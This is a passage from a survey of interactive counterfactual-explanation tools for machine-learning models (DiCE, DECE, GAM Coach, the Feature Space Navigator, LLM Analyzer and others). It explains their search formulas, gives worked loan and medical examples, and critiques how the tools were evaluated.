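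To help separate these explanations, a developer could vary only the number of inquiries and watch the score. If the score rises within the range that real applicants have, the model has learned an odd rule from its data. If it rises only outside that range, the search has reached a region where the model had no training cases, and tighter limits on the search would prevent this.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that AdViCE could not restrict the search for counterfactuals while the user was working. They could see that most ways to get approved required changing features that nobody can change quickly, but not whether there were other ways. The tool also has to compute counterfactuals for the entire dataset, which takes longer as the data grow. Like ViCE, it came without a user study.

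### DiCE: several answers instead of one

A person who cannot use the first suggestion might be able to use another. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a software library that searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once. It is a search engine for other programs to build on and has no display of its own. To find k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k for an original case x, it solves

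minimise over c₁, …, c_k:  (1/k) · Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) · Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first two terms do the same work as in Wachter and colleagues' formula, pushing each counterfactual to the desired output y and keeping it close to the original. The third rewards variety. K is a table with one row and one column for each counterfactual, whose entries are

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

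An entry is 1 when two counterfactuals are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The determinant, det(K), reduces the table to one number. For two counterfactuals at a distance D from each other, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², so an identical pair scores 0 and a pair at a distance of 2 scores 0.89.

Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1. Suppose that the nearest counterfactual lies at a distance of 1 from the original, and that the search is choosing a second one to go with it. The lowest total wins:

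| Second counterfactual | Distance term | Reward for variety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| At distance 2 from both the original and the first | 0.75 | 0.89 | −0.14 |
| At distance 4 from both | 1.25 | 0.96 | 0.29 |

The reward soon levels off, so the search looks for a second suggestion that is clearly different from the first but not needlessly far away.

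Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four public datasets. Nearly all the counterfactuals it returned were valid and distinct, even when it had to produce ten at once. Searches without the variety term returned more duplicates or failures as the number requested grew. However, DiCE's suggestions were further from the original case.

Examples from Mothilal and colleagues show that a varied set of counterfactuals can be of little use to the person concerned. One example is a single 22-year-old woman from the US census data, with a high-school education and a service job. The model predicted that she earned no more than $50,000. Three of her four counterfactuals made her at least 12 years older, and one of these also made her a man. The fourth kept her at 22 but had her finish professional school, get married and work 57 hours a week. Another example is a Black defendant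 with ten prior offences, whom a model expected to reoffend. One of her four counterfactuals changed only her race, to white. Mothilal and colleagues point out that she could not act on this, but that it raises the question of racial bias in the model.

Mothilal and colleagues also checked the counterfactuals for impossible changes in education. More than a third of those that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they included a higher degree without an increase in age. The share was about half among people with advanced degrees, because many suggestions involved losing a degree. DiCE can filter these out afterwards if the user supplies rules, such as that education never falls. It also lets the user fix features, set permitted ranges and weight features differently.

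Mothilal and colleagues used a very simple program, rather than human participants, to estimate how well someone could learn from the counterfactuals. The program was given the original case and its counterfactuals, and predicted the model's output for a new case by copying the output for the nearest of these cases. In one test on the census data, with four counterfactuals, it scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines two kinds of accuracy. LIME, a widely used method that approximates a model near one case with a weighted sum, scored 0.19.

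On most datasets, the stand-in did about as well with counterfactuals from searches that ignored variety. The test therefore supports the idea that counterfactuals convey information about a model, but gives little reason to think that varied ones teach people more. Mothilal and colleagues called a study of real people the "gold-standard test" and left it for later, along with the question of whether too many options would overwhelm users. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still takes DiCE as its starting point.

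### DECE: ranges, locks and groups

*DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) adds a display to a counterfactual search modelled on DiCE's. For a single case, the user enters feature values with sliders, then chooses how many counterfactuals to generate and how many features each may change. She can also lock a feature or limit it to a range. For example, she could specify that blood pressure may fall but not rise, which users could not do in ViCE.

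The search adjusts the features step by step, following the gradient. It keeps a locked feature fixed by setting its gradient to zero. If a feature has a permitted range, the search regularly moves any value outside that range back to the limit. It then keeps only the few features that changed most and searches again with those. Finally, it rounds values that must be whole numbers, such as a count of pregnancies, and makes small repairs if the rounding has undone the change in prediction.

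DiCE penalizes a counterfactual until its score reaches about 73%, whereas DECE stops penalizing it once the score passes 50%. The changes DECE suggests can therefore be smaller, but they may leave no margin. An applicant who fell slightly short of the target, or whose lender updated the model in the meantime, could be rejected again.

Cheng and colleagues demonstrated DECE with three invented users. One of them, Vincent, is a computer-science student who wants to get into a master's programme. He locks his university's rating and asks for 15 counterfactuals. More than half require a higher score on one of two standardised tests than he thinks he can manage. He caps both test scores, locks his grade average, and searches again. The remaining results all include a stronger recommendation letter and a score above 315 on the GRE, an admissions test on which he has 310. He decides to raise his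 GRE score to 317, improve his English test score from 96 to 100 and get a better letter.

The scenario shows how ranges and locks can turn useless suggestions into a plan that a person might attempt. But Vincent downloaded a model trained on a public dataset, and the university that will judge his application does not use that model. DECE has calculated only that the downloaded model's output would change if he carried out the plan.

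DECE tests rules about groups, of the form "people like this always get that prediction". The user sets a range for each feature, and the program looks for counterfactuals to the cases inside those ranges. It lets one feature vary freely at a time and keeps the others within their ranges. A counterfactual that falls within all the ranges disproves the rule. If the search finds none, Cheng and colleagues regard the rule as well supported, though a gradient search can miss counterexamples.

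Billy, the second invented user, has trained a network to judge credit risk from records of 1,000 Germans. He selects wealthy men with good jobs who want to buy a car, and then women with the same profile. The model approves all 56 men and 29 of the 30 women, so approval rates barely differ. The counterfactuals show a larger difference. When only the loan amount could change, the search had to raise it above 10,000 Deutschmarks to get a man rejected, but less than 6,000 was enough for some women. This is the best argument in the three papers for showing counterfactuals to developers, because the decisions alone don't show that some people are closer to rejection than others. With only 30 women in the group, the difference is a reason to investigate further, which Billy does.

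In the third, less reassuring scenario, Emma, a medical student, examines a model that predicts diabetes from the records of 768 women. She suspects that it classifies everyone under 40 with low glucose as healthy, and uses counterexamples to narrow this rule, adding limits on body-mass index, family history, pregnancies and blood pressure. But her final rule leaves out the limits on pregnancies and blood pressure and loosens the one on family history, so it again covers the exceptions she had just found.

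Emma also notices that the search keeps lowering blood pressure to turn healthy patients into diabetic ones. Similarly, ViCE found that higher blood pressure would make a patient "healthy". Some records in Emma's data list a blood pressure of 0, probably because the value is missing. She switches to a model trained on cleaner data, but the pattern remains. She then reads that nerve damage from diabetes can lower blood pressure, and concludes that she has gained new knowledge.

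Cheng and colleagues present this as a success. The medical explanation may be right, but Emma has not tested it, and people can find a plausible story for many accidental patterns. If the explanation is right, diabetes causes low blood pressure, and raising blood pressure would not prevent the disease.

The only real users were three medical students, each with a year's clinical internship. After a 30-minute introduction, they explored the diabetes data for 20 minutes. Two found the tool easy to use, while the third misread the lines in one display until she had seen more examples. One thought the group view would help her decide when a patient needed treatment, but the other two considered it more useful for research. One wanted to see medical reference ranges, because the histograms of other patients' values did not help her much.

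Two of the three students were concerned about recommending that patients use DECE alone to look for suggestions, because patients' knowledge varies so widely. They preferred to use it themselves on a patient's behalf. The students gave informed opinions about a possible use, but they had no task on which they could succeed or fail. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they still needed to study developers, data scientists and lay people.

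### DiCE in Microsoft's dashboard

DiCE has reached practitioners mainly through Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard, a set of tools for checking models on its Azure Machine Learning platform. According to Minsoo (2022) in *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning*, Microsoft introduced the dashboard in December 2021. It supplies much of what ViCE lacked. Users can request a varied set of counterfactuals, copy one, edit any value and see how much the prediction changes. They can also choose which features may vary and within what ranges.

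Microsoft's *Counterfactuals analysis and what-if* lists three methods that work with any model, so the dashboard does not depend on gradients. One samples random points near the original, another improves earlier candidates with a genetic algorithm, and the third returns the nearest suitable records from the training data, much as the What-If Tool does. According to Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio*, if the user generates at least ten counterfactuals for a case, a chart ranks the features by how often they change. This ranking has the same problem as the Boston police data, since a feature may appear often because the search can change it easily.

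Microsoft illustrates the component with a loan applicant named Taylor, who would have got the loan with $10,000 more in annual income and two fewer credit cards. It says such information shows people how to get the outcome they want. But the dashboard is for data scientists, product managers, risk officers and auditors, so Taylor would learn of the result only if one of them passed it on. A separate part of the dashboard uses historical data to estimate how changing a feature would affect a real-world outcome, rather than the model's prediction.

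The dashboard is still in service, although the research behind it has ended. In March 2025, a moderator in Microsoft's *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio* (2025) told users of an older explanation feature to move to the dashboard. Microsoft's *AI on Azure*, from October 2026, still lists Azure Machine Learning among the company's options for training and running models. Microsoft Research's *DiCE* (2019) now carries a notice that the project has ended and its pages are an archive. The library is still available, and piwheels' *dice-ml* lists version 0.12, from July 2025, as the latest.

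### What a demonstration without independent users can establish

One printed example is enough to prove that something is possible. The example of the patient with the blood-pressure arrows shows that a correct counterfactual can be dangerous advice, and a reader needs no user study to accept this. Billy's loan example shows that a model can approve two groups at nearly the same rate while one group is closer to rejection. Anyone with the model and the data could rerun both examples.

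Examples that developers choose cannot show how common either result is. Mothilal and colleagues came closest when they counted infeasible changes in education, which required only a rule and a computer. ViCE's developers could similarly have run the search on every rejected applicant and reported how many got a suggestion and how many of those suggestions involved more credit inquiries.

It is harder to tell from a demonstration whether a tool helps people, because invented users ask questions that the display can answer and draw the conclusions their creators intend. A researcher could test the tools meant for developers by planting faults in several models and counting how many each developer found with and without the tool. To test the tools meant for people affected by a model's decisions, the researcher could mix harmful suggestions with sensible ones and see who followed the harmful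 ones.

The papers give some reason to expect that people would miss bad suggestions. In 2020, Gomez and colleagues described the extra credit inquiries as manageable. A year later, when AdViCE showed them many rejected applicants at once, they questioned the same kind of suggestion. A rejected client would see only her own arrows and know much less about the model than the researchers did.

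## A usage-log study: GAM Coach and people posing as loan applicants

GAM Coach is a web tool for people whom a model has turned down. Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*GAM COACH*, 2023) built it because earlier methods left developers to decide which changes were realistic. A developer cannot know that one applicant's income is fixed or that another is about to move house, so GAM Coach lets applicants specify which changes are realistic for them. Its test was larger than those of ViCE and DECE, with 41 people using the tool while it logged their actions.

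Wang and colleagues imagine a bank sending an applicant a link to GAM Coach with its rejection. The page opens with the applicant's data loaded and shows five plans, each a counterfactual that the model would approve. She can move sliders to see how other values would change the score, state what she can and cannot change, and ask for five new plans.

### A score made of curves

GAM stands for generalized additive model. The lender's formula from the first section is a very simple one, which adds a term for income and a term for debt, each a straight line. In general, a GAM lets each term be a curve, so income might count for a lot up to some level and for little beyond it:

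S = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

S is the total score, β₀ is a constant, and f₁ is the curve for the first feature. Each term in the final sum covers a pair of features, so low debt, for example, can count for more if the applicant has been in their job for years. The model then converts S to a probability. An S of 0 corresponds to 50%, so the model approves anyone whose S is at least 0.

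GAM Coach works with a type of GAM called an explainable boosting machine. Training divides each numeric feature into bins that hold equal numbers of training cases and gives each bin its own score, so the feature's curve moves in steps. To make a prediction, the program looks up one score for each feature and each pair of features in the model, then adds them. Wang and colleagues chose these models because they are about as accurate as neural networks on tabular data, yet simple enough for a web browser to recalculate the prediction while the user drags a slider.

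The staircase also simplifies the search, because the score changes only when a value crosses into another bin. The program only has to consider moving each feature to the nearest value in each of its other bins.

### Choosing the cheapest combination

For every possible move, the program works out in advance a gain g, which is how much the move adds to the score, and a cost d, which is how far it takes the feature from its present value. It then solves this problem:

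minimise  Σ d(i, b) · v(i, b)

subject to  Σ g(i, b) · v(i, b) + Σ h · z ≥ −S

Here v(i, b) is 1 if the plan moves feature i to bin b and 0 otherwise. For each feature, at most one v(i, b) can be 1. The constraint requires the gains to cover the shortfall, so an applicant whose total is −1 needs gains of at least 1.

The second sum covers pairs of moves. Its switch z is on only when the plan makes both moves in a pair, and h is the extra gain from making them together. This makes z the product of the two moves' own switches, v₁ and v₂. The inequalities z ≤ v₁, z ≤ v₂ and z ≥ v₁ + v₂ − 1 have the same effect without multiplying unknowns together. The result is an integer linear program, a standard kind of problem in which all the unknowns are whole numbers and every formula only multiplies them by constants and adds the results.

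Existing solvers find the easiest combination of changes exactly. Unlike ViCE's greedy search, they cannot miss two changes that work only together, provided the model includes a term for the pair. They can also establish that no combination covers the shortfall, and the tool's documentation, poloclub's *GAM Coach*, promises a best plan only "if feasible". Ustun and colleagues had offered a similar guarantee for models that add up weighted features, and GAM Coach extends it to models with curves. The guarantee does not apply to neural networks, for which Wang and colleagues suggest running the program on a linear approximation and checking each plan against the real model.

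To produce several plans, the program solves the problem, excludes the combination just found and solves it again. As Wang and colleagues describe it, this rule would allow the next plan to differ from the last by only one bin, whereas DiCE favors counterfactuals that are far apart.

Wang and colleagues compared GAM Coach with two other methods on 378 rejected applicants from LendingClub, an American lending website. GAM Coach's plans changed 2.2 features on average, compared with 10.3 for a genetic algorithm and 10.8 for a search of existing records. Microsoft's dashboard offers both of these other kinds of method. As Wang and colleagues point out, GAM Coach was bound to have the smallest distance because it calculates the minimum. The difference in the number of changes still matters, since few people could act on a plan with ten of them. GAM Coach's exact search is also fast, taking between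 half a second and three seconds with 120 features in a laptop's browser.

Which change has the lowest cost still depends on how the program sets the costs. For numeric features, Wang and colleagues divide the change by the median absolute deviation, as Wachter and colleagues do. For categorical features, the cost is 1 minus the share of training cases in the new category, so moving to a category that holds half the cases costs 0.5, and moving to one that holds 1% costs 0.99. The program then rescales these costs so that their average matches that of the numeric ones. Switching between 500 equally common police officers costs nearly the maximum under this rule, but almost nothing under the What-If Tool's.

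The rule treats common circumstances as easier to reach, but often they aren't. Many borrowers have a mortgage, but a tenant cannot get one just because it would help their application. Wang and colleagues accept that no distance measure is right for everyone, so they let applicants adjust how much each change counts.

### How preferences enter the search

The applicant has three kinds of setting, and each alters the program in a simple way:

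- **Difficulty.** She can rate how hard a feature is to change. The program multiplies all of that feature's costs by 0.1 for "very easy", 0.5 for "easy", 1 for "neutral", 2 for "hard" and 10 for "very hard". If she chooses "impossible", it removes the feature's switches, which locks the feature.
- **Range.** She can set the lowest and highest values she would accept, or tick the acceptable categories. The program removes the switches for everything else.
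- **Number of changes.** She can limit a plan to p features, which adds the constraint Σ v(i, b) ≤ p. The default limit is four.

In an invented example of how these settings interact, an applicant for a $15,000 loan has a total of −1.0 and can make only four changes in the model. Credit utilisation is the share of her available credit that she is using.

| Move | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow $12,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
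| Borrow $9,000 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Cut credit utilisation by 20 points | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Go from renting to a mortgage | 0.9 | 2.0 |

She then adds one setting after another, keeping the earlier ones:

| New setting | Cheapest plan | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Borrow $9,000, cut utilisation | 1.4 |
| Loan of at least $12,000 | Cut utilisation, get a mortgage | 2.4 |
| Home ownership "very easy" | Cut utilisation, get a mortgage | 0.6 |
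| Credit utilisation "impossible" | Borrow $12,000, get a mortgage | 0.7 |
| At most one change | None exists | – |

The last row is informative in its own way, because it tells the applicant that she must relax something.

As in DECE, a range can limit a change to one direction, so an applicant can specify that her income may rise but not fall. The program will still change a feature rated "very hard" if the alternatives have even higher costs. Only the relative ratings matter, so marking every feature "easy" halves all the costs but leaves the lowest-cost plan the same.

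Wang and colleagues chose the multipliers for their noticeable effect on plans for six datasets, not by measuring how much harder a "hard" change is for people. Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, note that people find it difficult to put numbers on their preferences. They tried a guided interface that learns the costs from users' reactions to its plans. To reduce the wait between rounds, Fragkathoulas and Pitoura (2025), in *UGCE*, propose updating earlier counterfactuals when the user changes her constraints, instead of starting from scratch.

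### Eve's $15,000 loan

Wang and colleagues illustrate the settings with a fictional applicant, Eve, whom a bank has refused a $15,000 loan. One of her first five plans would have her borrow $9,000 instead and make two other changes. She is unwilling to give up $6,000, so she sets the lowest acceptable loan at $12,000. She and her partner are moving next month into a flat they have just bought, so she selects "mortgage" as the only acceptable type of home ownership and marks the change "very easy". She also limits plans to two changes. One of the next five plans would have her hold a mortgage and borrow about $200 less.

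Elsewhere in the same paper, Wang and colleagues use a switch from renting to a mortgage as an example of advice that most applicants could not follow. It suited Eve because she was about to move, which the bank's data did not show. No improvement to the distance formula could have revealed this, so her case is a good argument for asking the applicant.

However, the plan changes only Eve's home ownership. In the loan example, poloclub lists the number of mortgage accounts and the total number of credit accounts as separate features, and Eve's new mortgage would increase both. When she reapplies, the model will score different values from those GAM Coach tested, and her total could be higher or lower than the plan assumed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent. They note, for example, that using less of one's available credit is also likely to change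 one's FICO score, a widely used American credit rating.

The $200 cut has a weakness too. Because the model's score changes in steps, such a small cut can matter only if it moves the loan into another bin. The solver picks the smallest change that works, so its plan always stops at the near edge of a bin and has as little margin as some of DECE's suggestions.

### A receipt that the bank signs

When Eve has found her plan, she downloads a receipt. Wang and colleagues credit the idea to Wachter and colleagues, and describe the receipt as a contract in which the bank guarantees the loan if the applicant makes all the listed changes. In GAM Coach, the receipt is a text file containing the time, Eve's original data, the plans she saved, and a hash of the model's weights, a short code that identifies the exact version of the model. The bank signs the file with a private cryptographic key. Anyone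 with the matching public key can check that the bank issued the receipt and that nobody has altered it.

The signature proves what the bank told Eve, but the bank would have a duty to lend only if it had promised to. Such a promise would shift the risk of a model change from applicants to the bank. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) states the usual assumption that a counterfactual guarantees the outcome only if the classifier is still the same when the person reapplies. If Eve's receipt included the promise, the bank would have to approve her even if it had replaced the model and the new one classified her as a bad risk.

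That might be acceptable for a month, but some plans take far longer. Another of Wang and colleagues' fictional users, a county manager called Hal, wants a government grant. He plans to reduce the share of adults without a high-school diploma by 4.27%, using a programme with an eight-year target. Few lenders or governments would keep an offer open that long, and Wang and colleagues do not describe an expiry date.

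A usable contract would also have to specify how closely the applicant must follow the plan. Eve might borrow $300 less instead of $200 less, or her income might dip before she reapplies. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls a counterfactual x′ stable if there are limits l and u, with l < x′ < u for every feature, such that the model gives the desired decision for all inputs between them. If her receipt stated such limits, Eve would know how far her circumstances could vary before she lost the guarantee. The GAM Coach plan closest to the applicant's current situation generally fails this test when it changes a numeric feature, because the new value sits at the edge of a bin and a value just short of it would lead to rejection. Asking for slightly more than the minimum change would give the applicant some room.

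The demonstration version runs entirely in the user's browser, but a bank would need to sign receipts on its own server, since anyone who obtained the private key could forge them. A bank might also worry about showing applicants so much of its model, because, as Wang and colleagues recognise, people could use the tool to game the model or copy it. They suggest that a bank could block changes that do not make anyone a better borrower, such as opening more credit cards.

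### How the study worked

Wang and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. On average, the recruits rated their familiarity with machine learning at 2.7 out of 5. They watched a three-minute tutorial and answered eight simple questions about what the tool showed after certain actions. The analysis covers the 41 who got at least four right.

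Each participant then pretended to be a rejected loan applicant. They looked through the tool's records of 500 people whom a model trained on LendingClub data had rejected, chose someone they felt comfortable pretending to be, and could edit that person's details. They used GAM Coach freely until they had saved at least one plan they would be satisfied with. Finally, they explained why they had chosen it and why they had not chosen two of the initial plans, and filled in a survey. The tool logged their settings, the values they tried and the plans they generated.

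### What the participants chose

The 41 participants saved 63 plans, which changed 2.1 features on average. The loan amount accounted for 26% of the changes, the FICO score for 19% and credit utilisation for 11%. Participants said they preferred plans that they could control, that required little of them, or that would benefit them regardless. One liked a plan to reduce credit utilisation because it was "good for me anyway". Another rejected a plan that required a higher income because "my income is fixed".

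Borrowing less is the easiest of these changes to carry out, because an applicant can do it the same day. But she also gets less money, so the tool has helped her find an acceptable compromise more than a way to become a stronger applicant. The FICO score, like the rating that Gomez and colleagues locked in their home-credit example, changes only as a result of other behaviour, such as paying bills on time. Nearly a fifth of the changes that participants accepted therefore specified a result but not the steps to achieve it.

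Participants disagreed about how easy the loan amount was to change. They had marked it "very easy" to change for six of the saved plans and "impossible" for nine, so no default could have suited both groups. This is the study's best evidence for letting users set their own constraints, and it does not depend on a comparison with another tool. However, the participants were imagining someone else's finances, and real applicants might disagree more or less.

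### Did the settings lead to better plans?

Of the 41 participants, 33 chose plans that reflected their own settings, and eight chose from the first five plans, which were the same for everyone with the same data. The median participant went through three rounds, and finding a satisfactory plan took 8 minutes and 38 seconds on average. Difficulty ratings shaped 49 of the 63 saved plans, and ranges shaped 44. Twelve participants lowered the limit on the number of changes, seven of them to a single feature.

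Wang and colleagues conclude that people prefer personalised plans. The figures are consistent with this, but the study had no control group, and there are other reasons to expect most participants to choose a later plan. In three rounds, a participant sees five default plans and ten personalised ones. Picking one of the 15 at random would give a personalised plan two times out of three, which is not far below the 80% in the study. Participants who liked a default plan could also stop at once, so those who continued were mostly people the defaults had not satisfied. Some said they had skipped the first plans just to see what else there was.

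The study could have included a control group who pressed the same button but received new default plans that ignored their settings. If that group had been just as satisfied after three rounds, the benefit would have come from seeing more plans. Wang and colleagues say that there was no established tool to use as a baseline, and that they tried to compensate by making the settings optional. This shows how many people used the settings, but it doesn't measure how much the settings helped.

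The study also cannot show how many people would have found no acceptable plan, because the task required everyone to save at least one. Participants didn't have to carry out their plans either, so agreeing to raise an imaginary person's credit score took no effort.

### Trying values by hand

The task did not require participants to try hypothetical values with the sliders, but 32 of them did. The median person in this group tried 5.5 values across three features. Counting each person's features separately, the group explored 99, and the plan on the screen changed only 39 of them. People evidently wanted to ask what-if questions as well as receive suggestions, and they rated this function among the best in the survey.

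These participants later set a preference for 49 of the 99 features they had explored (49%) and for 87 of the 634 they had not explored beforehand (14%). Exploring a feature may have helped them decide what to ask for, or they may have explored and set preferences for the same features because those were the ones they cared about. Twenty of the 32 chose a plan that changed a feature they had explored, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

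Judging from the logs, people also needed some time to learn the settings. Of those who set a difficulty, 28% immediately changed it again, usually to a more extreme level. Of those who set a range, 88% immediately changed it again, though this may be partly because setting both ends means dragging two handles.

On average, participants rated the tool 5.0 out of 7 for ease of use, 4.9 for ease of understanding and 5.1 for enjoyment. These scores are probably a little generous, because the quiz meant to catch careless or fraudulent answers would also have removed people who could not follow the tool. One participant said the tool would have taken much longer to learn without the tutorial, and another expected people who knew less about finance to struggle. Mechanical Turk workers are somewhat younger and better educated than American internet users in general, so Wang and colleagues warn that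 real applicants might find the tool overwhelming.

### Advice that made no sense

Seven of the 41 participants reported plans they found strange. One received two plans for the same person, one raising the loan amount by $13 and the other lowering it by $1,613. Another thought that asking for an extra $13 "seemed like a bug". A third used the sliders and found that the model would approve a loan for a wedding but not for home improvement.

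The staircase probably explains the $13. Training gives each bin its own score, and the scores need not fall steadily as loans get larger. If the next bin up has a higher score and starts $13 above the applicant's loan, asking for slightly more is the easiest way to gain points. Like ViCE's extra credit inquiries, the suggestion accurately reflects the model but is useless as a guide to creditworthiness.

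It is encouraging that people without machine-learning expertise noticed such faults, and Wang and colleagues present this as a benefit of transparency. But they asked about odd plans in the survey, so the figure does not show how many people would have objected unprompted. They also do not report how many participants received a strange plan, so the proportion who noticed is unknown. Some may have seen one and thought nothing of it.

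A developer can repair this kind of fault more easily in a GAM than in a neural network, because she can see and edit the curve for the loan amount. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers generate plans for many rejected cases and correct the model before any applicant sees it. They also say a version for real lending would need further research with legal and financial experts and the people it would affect.

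### The Feature Space Navigator: no search and no settings

GAM Coach still relies on a cost formula, even though the applicant can adjust it. In *User-Driven Counterfactual Generator*, Beretta, Cappuccio and Marchiori Manerba (2023) object to using such formulas at all. They say a typical formula is the same for everyone, never changes in response to feedback, and treats a $300 raise as equally hard for someone who earns $1,000 and someone who earns $3,000. The difficulty of a change can also depend on facts that no dataset holds, such as which jobs are available nearby.

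GAM Coach answers part of this criticism, since users can change the costs after every round. Developers can also measure income on a logarithmic scale, so that equal percentage rises have the same cost. But Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, points out that most formulas are symmetric, so that moving from a worse value to a better one has the same cost as moving back. GAM Coach's numeric costs are symmetric too, so a rise in income has the same cost as an equal fall unless the user sets a range.

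*An interactive interface for feature space navigation* (Cappuccio and Rinzivillo, 2024) presents the Feature Space Navigator, which has no cost formula because it does not search. It gives the user a slider for each feature, coloured to show the score the model would give at each value if nothing else changed. When she moves one slider, the program recalculates the colours on all the others. With 20 features and ten positions on each slider, this takes 200 runs of the model, which is fast enough to feel immediate. The user doesn't state any constraints and leaves alone the features she cannot change.

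Beretta demonstrates the tool on the German credit data. A rejected applicant first asks for a smaller loan, which improves the score, but not enough. She then changes the repayment period, and the model classes her as a good risk. She has found a counterfactual by hand, using colours that showed which changes looked promising before she made them.

However, the colours show the effect of changing only one feature at a time. In the ViCE example where less debt and more time in the job helped only together, each slider alone would show a barely visible improvement, and the user would have to move one before the colours showed that moving the other would help. If she gave up, she would not know whether a solution existed, whereas GAM Coach's solver could determine this.

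Relying on the user's judgement also assumes that she knows how her circumstances affect one another. For example, shortening the repayment period raises the monthly payments unless the loan shrinks too, and she has to notice this herself. Beretta acknowledges that users can create combinations of values that make no sense in practice, and that exploring by hand becomes tiring or confusing as the number of features grows. He suggests light warnings about unrealistic values and highlighting the most influential features.

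In 2023, Beretta and colleagues wrote that only a user study could show whether the approach works, and Beretta still lists one as future work in 2026. The GAM Coach logs are some evidence that people would be willing to explore in this way, since most participants tried values without being told to, though they also had ready-made plans they could use instead.

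## Usability studies of tools for text, time series and conversation

The Feature Space Navigator can give every feature a slider because its input is a table. Film reviews and heartbeats recorded as 140 electrical readings have no such columns. A user can edit either by hand, but deleting one word may leave a sentence nobody would write, and moving one reading leaves a spike no heart would produce. The number of changes is also a poor measure of how much an edit matters, because replacing "great" with "terrible" alters one word of a review and reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can alter nearly every word and preserve it. A tool for text or signals therefore needs a definition of a small, sensible change before it can offer one.

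### Editing sentences in the Language Interpretability Tool

The Language Interpretability Tool, to which the What-If Tool's old dashboard now redirects users, leaves most of this decision to the user. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, describe a browser page where a practitioner loads a language-processing model and some text, edits a sentence and runs the model again. The tool can also generate new examples by swapping words, translating a sentence into another language and back, fetching similar examples from a dataset, or looking for small edits that fool the model. Each method implies a different notion of closeness. Translating back and forth roughly preserves the meaning, swapping a word preserves the rest of the wording, and fetching an example guarantees that the text comes from real data.

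In one case study, Tenney and colleagues tested how well a model that rates film reviews handles negation. The model correctly rated all 56 test sentences containing "not". They then edited one of these sentences, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", which the model had rated as negative. Removing "not" made the rating strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" in the original sentence made it mildly positive. A reader would expect both results, so the model seems to handle negation properly, at least in this sentence.

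Another case study measured how often a model correctly identified whether a pronoun referred to a worker, such as a technician, or to someone else in the sentence, such as a customer. For occupations in which fewer than a quarter of workers are women, the model correctly linked male pronouns to the worker 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time. Errors could be counted over many sentences because the researchers who built the dataset had written the variations in advance.

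Like the first reports on the What-If Tool, these are the developers' own cases, and Tenney and colleagues did not run a user study.

### Removing pieces of a prompt

LLM Analyzer automates the editing by making many shortened versions of a text, using grammar to decide which deletions are sensible. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) present it in *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* as a way to find out which parts of the text drive a language model's answer.

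The program divides their example sentence, "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck," into seven pieces, one of which is a marker for "and", and keeps only the combinations that leave a complete sentence. It treats "in the neck" as a single piece because deleting only "neck" would leave "in" without an object. "Intense" can be deleted by itself, but if "pain" is deleted, everything that describes the pain must be deleted too.

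Cheng and colleagues tried the method on 5,000 sentences from medicine, law, finance, education and news. It produced about 46 versions of each sentence, and a grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2% of the versions. But a grammatical version isn't always a fair test. Removing "pregnant" from a medical question leaves a grammatical question about a different patient, for whom another answer may be right. Users can therefore merge pieces of the sentence, hold some fixed, or type in replacements.

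The tool then runs the language model five times on every version, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. It records how often the answer passes a test the user has defined, such as whether it contains the name of a certain drug. Five runs are so few that if the model names the drug half the time, one version in 16 will score 0% or 100% by chance. The tool then estimates how much each piece raises or lowers the pass rate on average, and colours the pieces accordingly.

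A demonstration with an invented trainee doctor shows why it is useful to replace text as well as delete it. She examines GPT-3.5's answer to a question about a urinary infection in a woman 22 weeks pregnant. The model correctly chose nitrofurantoin, though the drug is unsuitable near the end of pregnancy. When she changes 22 weeks to 38, the model usually stops recommending it, but sometimes still does. These two digits matter more than whole phrases elsewhere in the question, which a rule based on grammar could not predict.

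Eight people tested the tool for about an hour each. They came from a university mailing list, all had used language models, and seven knew explanation methods already. After a demonstration, they had 20 minutes to explain GPT-3.5's answer to a question that required combining several facts. All eight finished. Cheng and colleagues report these ratings out of 5:

| Statement rated | Average |
|---|---|
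| Useful for what-if questions | 4.62 |
| Useful for finding what would change the answer | 4.38 |
| Easy to use | 4.12 |
| Useful for explaining why the model gave its answer | 3.75 |
| Useful for finding what could change without affecting the answer | 3.62 |
| Confident in using it | 3.50 |

The study had no comparison tool and did not score whether participants' explanations were right. Its firmest result is one participant's discovery that deleting two seemingly irrelevant pieces of the input made the model answer wrongly. Some participants found the display hard to read, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the extra flexibility may add mental work. *CafGa*, which also lets users choose the pieces, was compared with two automatic methods. Participants considered explanations made with *CafGa* more useful, but this result is also a rating.

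### Dragging a heartbeat across a map

*Interactive Counterfactual Generation for Univariate Time Series* (Schlegel, Rauscher and Keim, 2024) presents two ways for a user to change a signal. In the direct way, the user drags any reading up or down on a line plot while the original line stays visible behind it. This gives full control, but a realistic change to a heartbeat usually involves many neighbouring readings at once.

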